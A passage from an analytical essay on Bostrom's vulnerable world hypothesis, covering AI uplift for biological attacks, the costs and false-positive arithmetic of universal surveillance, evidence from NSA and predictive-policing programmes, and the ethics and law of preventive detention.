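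Ćirković likewise thinks that shrinking the residual would be worthwhile even if it never reached zero. He suggests that even a type-1 attack probably requires some minimum number of people and some coordination between them. He wants programmes to deradicalise people, including those embittered by repression. Nobody has yet shown how to halve the number of people who would destroy a city, and Ćirković accepts that the methods still need research.

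Bostrom's reasoning also weakens the case for imperfect surveillance. On his assumptions, a police force that stopped half of all attackers would reduce risk very little, about as much as halving the residual would. A force that stopped nine in ten would shift the threshold by a factor of ten and remove only about a quarter of the range. This explains why he demands almost perfect interception. If attackers are as rare as in the invented example, an imperfect police force would do much more good, but so would ordinary detective work and reducing recruitment to apocalyptic movements.

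### Biology and AI

Kallenborn and Ackerman consider biology the only existing technology with which terrorists could plausibly make and use a weapon capable of ending humanity, because a contagious agent multiplies and spreads by itself. They doubt that traditional methods could produce such an agent, given the natural limits on disease and people's ability to respond. Newer methods require less skill. Student teams at an annual international competition now do work that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could do several years ago. Experts disagree about how much these methods reduce the skill required. In one study, the US National Academies described serious bottlenecks to creating pathogens but acknowledged that scientists might overcome most or all of them in time. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged terrorists extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium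 term.

They published that judgement in 2023, and AI models have since become far more capable. A model that could coach a beginner through difficult laboratory work might greatly increase the number of people with both motive and competence. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that tested such coaching. They recruited 153 laboratory novices and gave some of them access to AI models from mid-2025, while the rest could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the whole series of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

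AI gave the novices no measurable advantage in finishing the work, but only about nine people finished in total, and a trial with so few successes could easily miss a substantial effect. A completion rate of around 6 per cent is not reassuring in itself either, since 6 per cent of 8,000 willing people would be nearly 500. It is more reassuring that completing such tasks is far from making a weapon. An attacker would also have to find a laboratory and work there without arousing suspicion.

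No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the evidence on them comes largely from the companies that make them. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. An organisation with money and staff, like Aum, might count as well resourced, but a lone person with a grudge would not. The statement suggests a growing danger from organised groups and states, and gives less reason to think that thousands of isolated individuals have become dangerous.

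### Protection that works without finding the attacker

Vaccines, masks and clean indoor air protect people no matter who released the disease, and they also work against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Bostrom himself recommends similar measures, including better air filtration, outbreak monitoring and stronger public health services.

Such defences do not have to be perfect, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each person would normally infect five others, a measure that blocks 60 per cent of infections reduces that number to two, and the disease keeps spreading. A second measure that blocks 60 per cent of the remaining infections reduces it to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. By contrast, a police system that stops nine attackers in ten still lets the tenth start a pandemic.

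Each measure leaves gaps, however. A vaccine has to suit the pathogen, and manufacturers need time to produce it in quantity. A mask protects only while someone is wearing it, so a disease that spreads unnoticed can infect many people before they put masks on. Cleaner air protects only people in buildings that have the equipment, and does little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects. None of these measures would protect crops from a plant disease or a city from a bomb, so they would not help if destroying a city became easy. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that protects against nuclear weapons.

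### Would faster progress bring the antidotes?

The critic in the 2022 exchange over Bostrom's paper argued that rapid progress is itself a defence. If every dangerous invention has an antidote somewhere in Bostrom's urn of possible inventions, drawing one ball at a time gives the antidote an even chance of coming out first. Drawing several at once may bring out both together, so broader research improves the odds. Faster research also shortens the period when a weapon exists and its antidote does not.

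Drawing more balls at once helps only a little. If an urn of a hundred balls contains one weapon and one antidote, drawing ten at a time instead of one raises the chance that the antidote comes out no later than the weapon from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent. Shortening the wait for the antidote could help more. If a weapon carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year until the antidote arrives, civilisation has a 60 per cent chance of surviving a ten-year wait and a 77 per cent chance of surviving a five-year one.

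But one commenter replied that a protective technology must be deployed as well as discovered. It may have to work everywhere and all the time, whereas an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place. Faster science could cut the search for a vaccine from five years to one without shortening the years of manufacturing and distribution that follow. It would also bring the next weapon sooner.

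The critic answered that "antidote" should mean something cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger if both appeared at once. Under that definition, simultaneous discovery is safe, but it is much harder to believe that every weapon has an antidote. He inferred that every weapon has one largely from how far beneficial inventions outnumber dangerous ones, but having many useful inventions does not guarantee that one will stop a particular weapon. Faster progress may still be a reasonable bet against diseases, where protective research has a good record, but it is a poor bet against weapons that act in seconds.

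### Choosing which technologies come first

Differential technological development would try to produce defences before the dangerous technologies they protect against, rather than speed up everything. Bostrom argues that this is worthwhile even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because the order and timing still matter. If a new weapon creates some risk every month until defences are ready, delaying it by a month could avoid a month of that risk. Researchers sometimes say that somebody else will make a dangerous discovery if they do not. Bostrom replies that if their work made no difference to when the discovery came, it would be a waste of time, so they should stop.

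The critic doubted that governments could choose well which technologies to restrict. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, would restrain law-abiding companies that wanted to make nuclear fuel but might not restrain North Korea. Broad restrictions would also hold back protective work. Kallenborn and Ackerman similarly warn that, after a limited biological attack, governments might restrict synthetic biology so severely that scientists would lack the tools to fight a later natural pandemic.

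These are good objections to broad bans, but they are much weaker against the protective half of the policy. A government can pay for air filtration and outbreak monitoring without predicting which pathogen will come next, and both would be useful even if no attacker ever appeared. However, differential development offers no protection against a danger nobody foresees.

Ćirković's proposed map of possible technologies is meant to reduce the number of surprises. He thinks people could build it partly through exploratory engineering, the study of devices that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly make, and partly through formal methods that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and computer models to rank technologies against several criteria. He cites an application of these methods to the aerospace industry.

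Ranking methods work only on options that somebody has already listed, and a black ball is among the inventions least likely to be listed. Ćirković acknowledges a version of this problem. If nobody has predicted a technology, its links to existing knowledge are probably weak, and some dangers may develop through social changes that are even harder to model. He answers with more failed predictions like Comte's, including Orville Wright's claim that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Such examples are a reason to attempt the map, but they don't show how many dangerous inventions would be missing from it. The map would be most useful for dangers that depend on several recognisable advances, because governments could prepare defences as each one arrived, and it would help little against a simple trick that someone finds by chance.

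David Manheim argues in *The fragile world hypothesis* (2020) that technological development can make a society so complex and interdependent that failures could spread from one system to another until the whole society collapsed. Such a collapse would require neither a black ball nor anyone who wanted it. Even if everyone wore a camera, the footage would show only people doing their ordinary jobs. The remedies would include spare capacity and systems that can run independently when others fail. Stored food and independent power supplies would not stop an attacker, but they could keep a terrible attack from causing the collapse of civilisation.

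## Could universal surveillance find an attacker in time?

Police have to find an attacker before he uses the weapon, whereas vaccines and clean air work no matter who he is. In 2019 Bostrom found it plausible that a state making the fullest use of existing technology could guard against a considerable part of the type-1 range, and he expected better technology to extend that protection. He also said that he would discuss the practical difficulties only briefly in his paper.

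### From the tag to the arrest

In the High-tech Panopticon, an alarm must pass from the tag to the AI software, from the software to an officer, and from the officer to the wearer or the police. An attacker could defeat the first step by finding a blind spot, such as a cupboard in a building where fixed sensors have replaced the tag. If the network failed, the software would have nothing to classify. An officer who received an alarm could question the wearer first, and an arrest might follow only after the wearer ignored repeated warnings.

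This gradual escalation suits innocent people, who can usually explain themselves in a few seconds, but the first question also warns a determined attacker that the police have noticed him. If he needs only a few more minutes, the officer would have done better to send a response unit at once. Routinely doing so, however, would also send armed police to the homes of a great many innocent people.

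### What would it cost?

Bostrom calculates that if watching one person for a year cost about $140, watching the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. World GDP that year was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the share about 1.2 per cent. Measured at purchasing power, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was nearer $135 trillion and the share about 0.8 per cent.

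His claim therefore held on only one of the two usual measures, and probably the less suitable one, since countries buy chips and cameras at world prices. The error is small, and growth and inflation have since more or less removed it. Watching today's 8.2 billion people at $140 each would cost about $1.15 trillion, just under 1 per cent of a world GDP of around $120 trillion.

It is harder to say whether $140 would be enough. He offers the figure as an example of a price that might become possible. It works out at 1.6 cents per person per hour, which has to pay for the tag, the network, the storage, the computing and the officers. In a country that produces $700 a head, $140 is a fifth of the national income, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system.

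Bostrom adds that at this price the system might pay for itself, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But it would save this money only if the police also used it against crimes such as burglary and assault. A version that raised the alarm only for mass murder, the narrow purpose he emphasises, would save very little on ordinary policing, so its defenders cannot count on these savings if they also promise to limit the system to that purpose.

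### Who would watch the recordings?

If people did all the watching in eight-hour shifts, each wearer would need three watchers a day. Software makes the idea conceivable by discarding nearly all the footage. Even if it passed on just one minute of video per person per day, officers would have 8.2 billion minutes, or about 137 million hours, to watch each day. That would fill eight-hour shifts for 17 million officers. Allowing for weekends and holidays, the stations would need around 28 million staff. At an average of $10,000, their salaries would use up about $35 of the $140.

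In a note, Bostrom suggests that the public could do some of this work. The software would send an anonymised clip to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, who would have a duty to watch it. If at least ten of them thought it needed investigation, the police would receive the full version. This would guard against a single prejudiced officer, but it would also multiply the viewing by a hundred. If the software flagged one minute per person per day, everyone on Earth would spend an average of an hour and forty minutes a day watching clips.

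Software that could do the officers' job as well as they do would remove the limit. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 essay on an online forum, argues that AI makes it cheaper to record, process and interpret information. The police once had to send someone from camera to camera to follow one person through a city, but software that recognises faces and ways of walking could follow whole crowds. If AI can review phone records at a small fraction of the old cost, police may find it worthwhile to check a hundred times as many. One reader of the essay recalled a student game in which each player had to track down a stranger. He found his target within an hour, using her Facebook page and a lecture timetable. Both were already available, so she had been protected mainly by the effort needed to combine them.

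Software can already read transcripts of speech cheaply. People say about 16,000 words a day, or a little over 20,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. In 2025, small language models cost about ten cents per million tokens. At that price, reading a transcript of everything one person says in a year would cost about 80 cents, and doing the same for everyone in the world would cost between $6 billion and $7 billion, not including the cost of making the transcripts.

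Video is much more expensive. If one camera produced 100 tokens per second, processing its footage continuously would cost about $315 per person per year, more than twice the whole budget. Engineers could reduce this by using simpler software to skip the hours when the wearer is asleep or watching television. Since prices have been falling, cost may not be an obstacle for long.

There is much less public evidence about how accurately AI would detect attackers. According to a reader's comment on the essay, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably identify her as the author of text she had never published. Another reader, a less public figure, said that an older model had identified him too, though he had tried it only once. A third pointed out that anyone can defeat this by asking a model to paraphrase the text first. These are anecdotes about recognising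 a writer's style, which is a different task from detecting a plot.

The essay began from a dispute in which Anthropic angered the US Department of War by refusing to drop its ban on domestic bulk surveillance. Both sides evidently thought this use was realistic enough to argue about, but the dispute does not show how often the software would be wrong, and at this scale even small error rates matter a great deal.

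### A thousand innocent people for every plotter

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person whom the software has flagged really is a plotter:

P(plotter, given a flag) = P(flag, given a plotter) × P(plotter) ÷ P(flag)

The base rate is how common plotters are in the population. If they are extremely rare, most of the people the software flags will not be plotters, even if the software is very accurate.

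If one person in a million is plotting mass murder, which is Bostrom's rate for people willing to destroy a city, a population of 8.2 billion contains 8,200 plotters. Software that detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would catch 8,118 plotters and miss 82. It would also flag about 8.2 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each plotter, so only about 0.1 per cent of the people flagged would be plotters. To flag only one innocent person per plotter, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in a million.

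Accuracy figures from laboratory tests can hide how many false positives a system would produce in the general population. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* mentions a neural network from 2018 that guessed from dating photographs whether people were gay, and was right about 80 per cent of the time in a test where half the people were gay. If one person in twenty is gay and the software is right about 80 per cent of each group, then among 1,000 people it will correctly identify 40 as gay and wrongly label 190 others, so fewer than one in five of its positive guesses will be correct.

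In the worked case, a flag still raises the probability of guilt from one in a million to one in a thousand, which most detectives would regard as a useful lead. If checking each flagged person took ten hours, about 50,000 investigators could check all 8.2 million in a year, and a world that could afford the cameras could also afford to employ them.

The workload is far larger if the error rate applies to each person every day rather than once, because continuous surveillance gives the software a new chance to make a mistake each day. At 0.1 per cent a day, it would flag 8.2 million innocent people daily, and the average person would come under suspicion about once every three years. At ten hours per case, this would require some ten million investigators. Any claim that such a system has a low false-positive rate therefore needs to state the period the rate covers.

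A second check could help. Suppose another program, or a team of officers, reviews every flag and also detects 99 per cent of plotters, but wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the innocent people flagged. About 82,000 innocent people remain under suspicion, roughly ten for each plotter caught, and the number of missed plotters rises from 82 to 163. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If the first program flags a chemist because her work resembles bomb-making, the second check will probably confirm the flag.

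What the police may do to the people they flag is a separate question. Bostrom imagines a frightened public accepting imprisonment at a ratio of 100 to one after attackers have destroyed several cities, and the ratio of 1,000 to one is ten times worse.

### If one attacker is enough

Missing only 82 of 8,200 plotters would give no protection against a weapon with which any one of them could end civilisation, though it would be an extraordinary achievement for any police force. If the plotters acted independently, keeping the total chance of missing anyone below 1 per cent would require a chance of missing each plotter of no more than about one in 816,000. Even that would not be good enough for long if a new group of the same size appeared every year, because the risk would accumulate.

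The software can miss fewer plotters if it treats more people as suspicious. Suppose it gives everyone a suspicion score, and the scores of plotters and of innocent people form two bell curves of equal width. If the program in the worked case lowered its threshold until it missed only one plotter in 816,000, it would flag about 24 per cent of innocent people, or nearly two billion. Real scores would not fit these curves so neatly, but missing fewer plotters would still mean flagging more innocent people unless the software became much better at telling the two groups apart.

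Such a low miss rate would also be hard to verify. Even if the system detected every attack that testers staged, they would need to stage about 2.4 million to be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was below one in 816,000. The staged attacks would have to resemble real ones, including those that used methods the testers hadn't thought of.

The requirement is far less demanding if attackers are rarer. Perhaps only eight people in the world have both the will and the skill, as in the earlier invented example where one willing person in a thousand was competent. The same software then gives very different results:

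| | 8,200 plotters | 8 plotters |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged | about 8.2 million | about 8.2 million |
| Innocent people flagged per plotter caught | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| Plotters missed, on average | 82 | 0.08 |
| Chance of missing at least one | virtually certain | about 8 per cent |
| Miss rate needed to keep that chance below 1 per cent | 1 in 816,000 | about 1 in 800 |

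If there were eight plotters, software with a 1 per cent chance of missing each one would make the world much safer, especially if most attempts would fail anyway. If only one attempt in twenty would succeed, the chance that any of the eight would escape detection and carry out a successful attack would be about 0.4 per cent. But the police would have to investigate a million innocent people for each real plotter, and investigators who are wrong that often will probably stop taking alarms seriously. Defenders of surveillance who argue that attackers are very rare can therefore tolerate the misses more easily, but they also have to accept many more false alarms for each plotter found.

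### What bulk phone records achieved

The best-documented test of mass surveillance against terrorism is the US National Security Agency's collection of telephone records. The agency began the program soon after the September 2001 attacks, and from 2006 a secret court approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records covered most Americans and showed which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

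The programme collected everyone's phone records, but analysts had to start each search from a suspect's number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. Analysts could then look up its contacts, their contacts, and those contacts' contacts. If every number had 100 contacts, a search could reach a million numbers. The programme was faster than asking phone companies for one suspect's records, covered a wider network, and went back five years, whereas companies had to keep records for only eighteen months.

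The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent US agency, examined the results in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215*. The intelligence agencies had put together a list of 54 successes for this programme and another one, and phone records had played a part in 12 of them. The Board, which saw classified material, sorted the 12 by what the records had contributed, counting some cases more than once:

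- In seven cases they added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots.
- In five they showed that a suspect or plot abroad had no apparent contacts in the United States.
- In four they helped investigators decide quickly which leads to follow.
- In one they arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. He had sent money to a foreign terrorist group and was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

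The Board knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to discover or disrupt a plot. It judged the programme's value "minimal", largely because the FBI usually had the same information from its own work. It acknowledged that intelligence builds up gradually and that a tool can be useful without supplying the decisive clue.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, under which the phone companies kept the records. In 2020 the same agency reported that this version had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

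*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014), a report from the New America Foundation, a think tank, examined what first led the authorities to each of 225 people linked to al-Qaeda or inspired by it. Bulk phone records did so in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and NSA surveillance of all kinds in 7.5 per cent. Traditional methods, including targeted intelligence operations, started most of the investigations. Bergen and colleagues thought the more common problem was that officials failed to understand or share information they already had. For instance, the authorities knew before the 2001 attacks that two of the hijackers were in the United States.

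Benjamin Wittes (2014), editor in chief of the legal site Lawfare, called this report "fatally flawed" in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*. He pointed out that the NSA mostly watches foreigners abroad, whereas the 225 people were American citizens and residents. The agency's best work might disrupt a plot overseas and never lead to a criminal case. Information can also help after an investigation has begun, such as when police need to know whether a bomber has accomplices still at large. Of the 105 separate incidents in the data, 24 took place before the phone programme gained its legal basis in 2006.

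These are good reasons not to treat 7.5 per cent as a measure of the NSA's contribution. They weaken the finding about phone records much less, because the Board reached a similar finding by a different method. It started from the government's own list of successes, which the agencies had every reason to make impressive, and gave credit for help at any stage of an investigation.

In a separate report that year, the Board took a more favourable view of the other programme on the list, which collected the content of messages from chosen foreign targets. The contrast supports targeted surveillance, but it also gives some support to defenders of the Panopticon, who can argue that content reveals more than a list of calls and that the phone programme failed partly because it collected so little information.

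### Predicting who will shoot, and where

Police forces have also tried to predict ordinary violence, which is common enough to provide plenty of data. In 2013 the Chicago Police Department drew up a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people whom its model placed at the highest risk of gun violence, as killers or victims. The department gave the names to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene before any violence occurred.

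Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice*. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and checked whether the city's homicide trend had changed. People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The CEBCP, a centre that reviews policing research, classifies the study as rigorous and its result as "no evidence of effect" in its catalogue entry *Individuals*.

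The blog post *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), on the site mathbabe, explains how such a list can appear to succeed. The police arrested scores of listed people, then cited the share of arrested people who were on the list as evidence of its accuracy. If officers use a list to decide whom to arrest, the arrests don't show whether it is accurate. A worldwide system would also be hard to test, because there is little proof that a plot stopped early would have gone ahead.

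Chicago tested a prediction and a response together, so the poor result may be due to the response. Commanders had names but no proven way to keep those people out of trouble. An officer in the Panopticon would have an easier task in this respect, because he could physically stop someone from assembling a bomb without having to change that person's life.

Software that predicts places has done no better in at least one city. In 2023 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, checked 23,631 predictions that a commercial program had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Each named a small area, a type of crime and a time. Fewer than 100 of them, under half of 1 per cent, matched a crime of that type later reported. Some crimes go unreported, and patrols may have prevented a few others, but there would have to be a great many such cases for the program to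 be accurate. Burglary and assault are common, so the base rate was far more favourable than it would be for mass destruction.

### Would a plot be easier to see?

A defender can object that this record is weak evidence of how well the Panopticon would work. The NSA programme collected phone numbers, and the software in Chicago and Plainfield tried to predict future crimes from past data. None of them showed what people were doing. The freedom tag would monitor people for preparations already under way, which is much easier than predicting who will someday shoot someone in anger.

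Mass destruction may also require more preparation than an ordinary murder. Aum Shinrikyo's members had to discuss their weapons, and the Columbine students had to build their propane bombs. A listening device could have picked up both activities. Very few innocent people do anything similar, so the false-positive rate for such behaviour could be far below 0.1 per cent. Encryption would not hide a plot because, as Bostrom notes, the authorities would not need to break codes if they could see everything people type and everything on their screens.

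Long preparation gives the software many chances to detect an attack. In Bostrom's example, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a pathogen. If the software had only a 1 per cent chance of noticing something wrong with each person on each day, it would have 1,825 chances over the year. If those chances were independent, the probability of missing every one would be about one in 90 million. On these assumptions, even mediocre software would meet the standard that seemed out of reach before.

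But the chances of detection on different days are probably not independent. If the software mistakes the project for vaccine research on the first day, it will probably make the same mistake on the last. Innocent people also risk being flagged every day. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a day, nearly a third of them would come under suspicion at least once in a year.

Biology is the hardest case, because harmful and legitimate work can use the same equipment and many of the same steps. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on an army scientist whose job involved handling anthrax, so a camera around his neck would have shown him doing what he was employed to do. Filling envelopes with it would have been impossible to explain, but that step is short and comes near the end, and he could have hidden his hands from the camera. A group working in a garage would be much easier to spot than one authorized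 researcher in an institute. Surveillance would therefore work best against amateurs, who are also the least likely to succeed unless the weapon becomes very easy to make.

If it does become that easy, there will be less time to notice an attacker. The bomb in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story needs glass, metal and a battery. Somebody who already has all three at home might put it together in minutes, leaving the software only one or two chances to detect it. The officer would have to understand the alarm and get someone to the door before the attacker finished, because a drone overhead could confirm what was happening but could not stop it.

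A weapon that nobody had anticipated would give the shortest warning. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining, a week later, how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The police might then have hours or days to act, while building the Panopticon would take many years, so he concludes that the system would have to exist beforehand. Its software would also have to learn to recognize the new weapon. General-purpose AI makes this more realistic than it was in 2019, since the authorities could give a model a written description instead of collecting thousands of examples, and the model could search stored recordings for anyone who had already started making the weapon.

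That description would amount to part of the recipe, and the officers reviewing alarms would need to know enough of it to tell an attack from a harmless experiment. If the stations employed 28 million people and one person in a million would use such a weapon, about 28 of those officers would. Careful vetting could reduce that number. Having AI do more of the reviewing would mean telling fewer people, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice the software's mistakes.

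## Restraining people before they have committed a crime

Cameras cannot physically stop anyone, so after the software flags someone and an officer agrees, the police still have to decide what to do to a person who has attacked no one and most likely never will.

The mildest response is a warning, which takes a few minutes of an innocent person's time. Refusing people materials is more serious. Bostrom suggests in a note that a state might merely bar people it has weak grounds to suspect from getting the equipment and ingredients that a weapon needs. A ban on buying laboratory supplies could end a biologist's career, possibly without anyone telling her why, though a retired accountant would hardly notice it. Such a ban also works only if the weapon needs something scarce.

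A compulsory tag is harsher still. Bostrom's partial version, in which only listed people wear tags, is meant as a possible substitute for prison. It involves monitoring far fewer people than tagging everybody would, but it is worse for each of them, because wearing a tag identifies them to their neighbours as suspected mass murderers.

Detention is the most severe measure, and Bostrom attaches numbers to it.

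### What a 1 per cent threshold means

Bostrom's threshold for detention is a 1 per cent chance that a person will attempt to destroy a city. Among people who only just cross it, about 99 in a hundred would be innocent. Other detainees would be well above the threshold, so the proportion of plotters in the whole group might be higher. If the average probability were 5 per cent, 95 in a hundred detainees would be innocent.

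Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept a harsher ratio of a hundred innocent people detained for every plotter. The average detainee would then have just under a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter, so some must fall below the threshold. At that ratio, 8,200 plotters worldwide would mean 820,000 innocent people in custody, and eight would mean 800. His prediction of how terrified voters would react is not based on a survey, and he does not claim that they would be right.

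But a probability of 1 per cent is hard to reach. If one person in a million is a plotter, the police need evidence about 10,000 times more common among plotters than among everyone else. The software in the earlier example raised the probability only to one in a thousand, so it would not justify detaining anyone under this rule. Even people the police already know to be violent may have less than a 1 per cent chance of committing a single murder. *Can we predict domestic homicide?* (McEwan, Spivak and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly 40,000 reports of family violence and found that more than 99 per cent of people with risk factors for killing a relative did not go on to do so.

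An accurate estimate of a 1 per cent chance that someone is a plotter would therefore require fairly specific evidence, such as a purchase, a recipe or a stated plan. But the indicators in Bostrom's scenario are unreliable. If they lead the state to estimate 1 per cent when the true probability is one in 10,000, it will jail 9,999 innocent people for each plotter while believing the number is 99.

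### Held for what they might do

The law professor Stephen Morse (1999), in *Neither Desert nor Disease*, asked why people fear preventive detention when they accept many other limits on liberty for the common good. States usually confine people because they have committed a crime or are dangerously ill, and neither reason applies to a sane person who has not yet committed a crime.

Someone detained to prevent a future attack is worse off than a criminal defendant, who can offer an alibi, because a detainee has no way to show that he would not have destroyed a city next year. While he is in custody, the absence of an attack also looks like proof that the policy works. A defender of preventive detention can say that it leaves the presumption of innocence intact, because the presumption is a rule for criminal trials and nobody is accusing the detainee of a past crime. That may be correct as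 a point of legal form. *Preventive Justice* (2014), by the legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, discusses a related protection, a presumption that people are harmless, which the state should override only in exceptional cases.

### Is it like quarantine?

States quarantine people who have done nothing wrong if they may be carrying a dangerous disease. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman argued in 1979 that anyone who accepts quarantine will find it hard to reject in principle the detention of dangerous people. The comparison has some force, because many people in quarantine turn out to be uninfected. A large proportion of harmless detainees is therefore not enough by itself to rule out preventive detention.

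In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas tests six reasons for thinking that preventive detention is always morally worse than quarantine in at least one respect. He writes about offenders who have already served their punishment. But he assumes for the sake of argument that they lost none of their relevant rights by committing crimes, so much of his reasoning also applies to people with no criminal record.

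Douglas quickly rejects four of the reasons. Preventive detention may often bring smaller benefits than quarantine, make people more likely to offend, stigmatise them more and burden disadvantaged people more, but each of these faults also occurs in some quarantines. For instance, an uninfected person confined among the sick may catch the disease, and tuberculosis is more common among homeless people and prisoners. The fifth reason is that criminal justice must never inflict more harm than a person deserves. Douglas replies that people in quarantine don't deserve harm either, and he sees no good reason to exempt health officials from the same rule.

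The last reason is that a plotter has to decide to attack and may still change his mind, whereas a virus can spread whatever its carrier wants. Douglas quotes the legal scholar Denise Meyerson, who sets out the complaint that detention denies people "the opportunity to choose differently". Douglas answers that barriers down the middle of a highway also physically stop drivers from hitting oncoming traffic, without appealing to anyone's reason, and insult nobody. A state can also reason with a detainee while holding him, for example by offering therapy.

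The comparison with a road barrier is a good defence of keeping a dangerous ingredient from everybody. It is a weaker defence of detention, because a barrier blocks all drivers alike, while detention requires someone to judge in advance which people would do harm on purpose.

Douglas's argument, if it succeeds, shows that preventive detention is not always worse than quarantine. He leaves open whether it is typically worse, and it looks worse for people suspected of being willing to destroy a city. Doctors can test for many infections, and most quarantines end within weeks. There is no test for willingness to destroy a city, and that willingness does not end after a set time, so detention on a 1 per cent suspicion could last for life.

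Compensating detainees would bring preventive detention a little closer to quarantine. *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* (Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues, 2017) connects quarantine with the duty to help others greatly when doing so requires little sacrifice. Two weeks at home on full pay might count as a small sacrifice, but years in custody would not, even in comfortable conditions. A state that detained people anyway should be able to afford compensation. Paying 820,000 innocent detainees $100,000 a year each would cost $82 billion, compared with more than $1 trillion for putting a tag on everyone in the world. The state would also have to pay the real plotters, since it could not tell them apart from the innocent.

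### Can higher stakes always justify weaker evidence?

Suppose that confining an innocent person for life is as bad as one death. On a simple comparison of expected harm, detention is then worthwhile whenever

probability of an attack × deaths it would cause > 1.

For a weapon that kills a million people, the threshold is one in a million. Bostrom estimates that at least one person in a million would be a willing attacker, so even a person about whom the police know nothing is a borderline case. For a weapon that kills all eight billion people, the threshold is about one in eight billion, and practically everyone meets it, including the guards.

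A defender could reply that the state should compare detention with the next mildest measure, rather than with doing nothing. Say a suspect has a 1 per cent chance of attacking, and an electronic tag with a police unit nearby would stop 99 per cent of attempts. These measures would cut the risk to one in 10,000, but with a million lives at stake that still amounts to a hundred expected deaths, so prison is still the better option under the formula.

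It makes sense to demand less certainty when the possible harm is greater, as people do when they evacuate a building over a bomb threat that is probably a hoax. But if the case for detaining someone rests only on the probability of harm multiplied by its size, a large enough harm can justify detention at any probability, however small. Very low estimates are also meaningless, because no investigator can distinguish a one-in-a-billion suspect from a one-in-ten-million suspect. Setting a lower limit requires a different kind of rule, such as one that allows detention only on evidence of something the person has done.

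### What existing law allows

Criminal law already lets police act well before an attack. In Britain, section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to do anything in preparation for an act of terrorism that one intends to commit or assist. Prosecutors must prove both the intention and the preparation beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard than a 1 per cent probability. But the preparation can be as ordinary as buying a rucksack, so a case can depend almost entirely on evidence of intention. Recordings of everything a suspect has ever said would greatly help prosecutors, but would also put people who joke, boast or fantasise about violence at risk of prosecution.

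Ministers have used other powers against people they suspect but cannot convict. After the September 2001 attacks, Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if they could not be deported. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2004 that this was incompatible with human rights law. Control orders followed in 2005. A minister who reasonably suspected someone of involvement in terrorism could impose a curfew, an electronic tag and limits on whom the suspect met. The government used control orders on 52 people.

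In 2011 Parliament replaced control orders with Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures, which are broadly similar but at first could last no more than two years. It raised the standard of proof to the balance of probabilities in 2015, then in 2021 lowered it to reasonable belief and extended the limit to five years. Britain thus moved from detention to electronic tagging for a few dozen suspects, much as Bostrom's note suggests. Even with so few suspects, and with judges reviewing their cases, Parliament changed the standard of proof twice within a decade.

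The European Union has regulated the use of AI to predict crime, rather than preventive restraint itself. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. The Act also does not apply to systems used only for national security.

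A police force that used AI to list people who might destroy a city, based on their age, beliefs and browsing habits, would probably break this law, but an intelligence service that compiled the same list might not. The ban might also not cover the Panopticon's software, since it reacts to what people are doing, and preparations caught on camera could count as verifiable facts.

### A murder-prediction project in Britain

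The EU ban does not bind Britain, where the Ministry of Justice recently tried to improve its predictions of who will commit serious violence. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, which the Guardian covered in April 2025, describes documents the civil liberties group obtained about this "Homicide Prediction Project". Under a data-sharing agreement, Greater Manchester Police supplied data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The ministry expected markers of mental health, addiction and self-harm to have "significant predictive power". The documents also mentioned "future operationalisation". But the Ministry of Justice (2023), replying to a *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, had said that it was studying people with at least one conviction and had no plans to give the police predictions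 for operational use.

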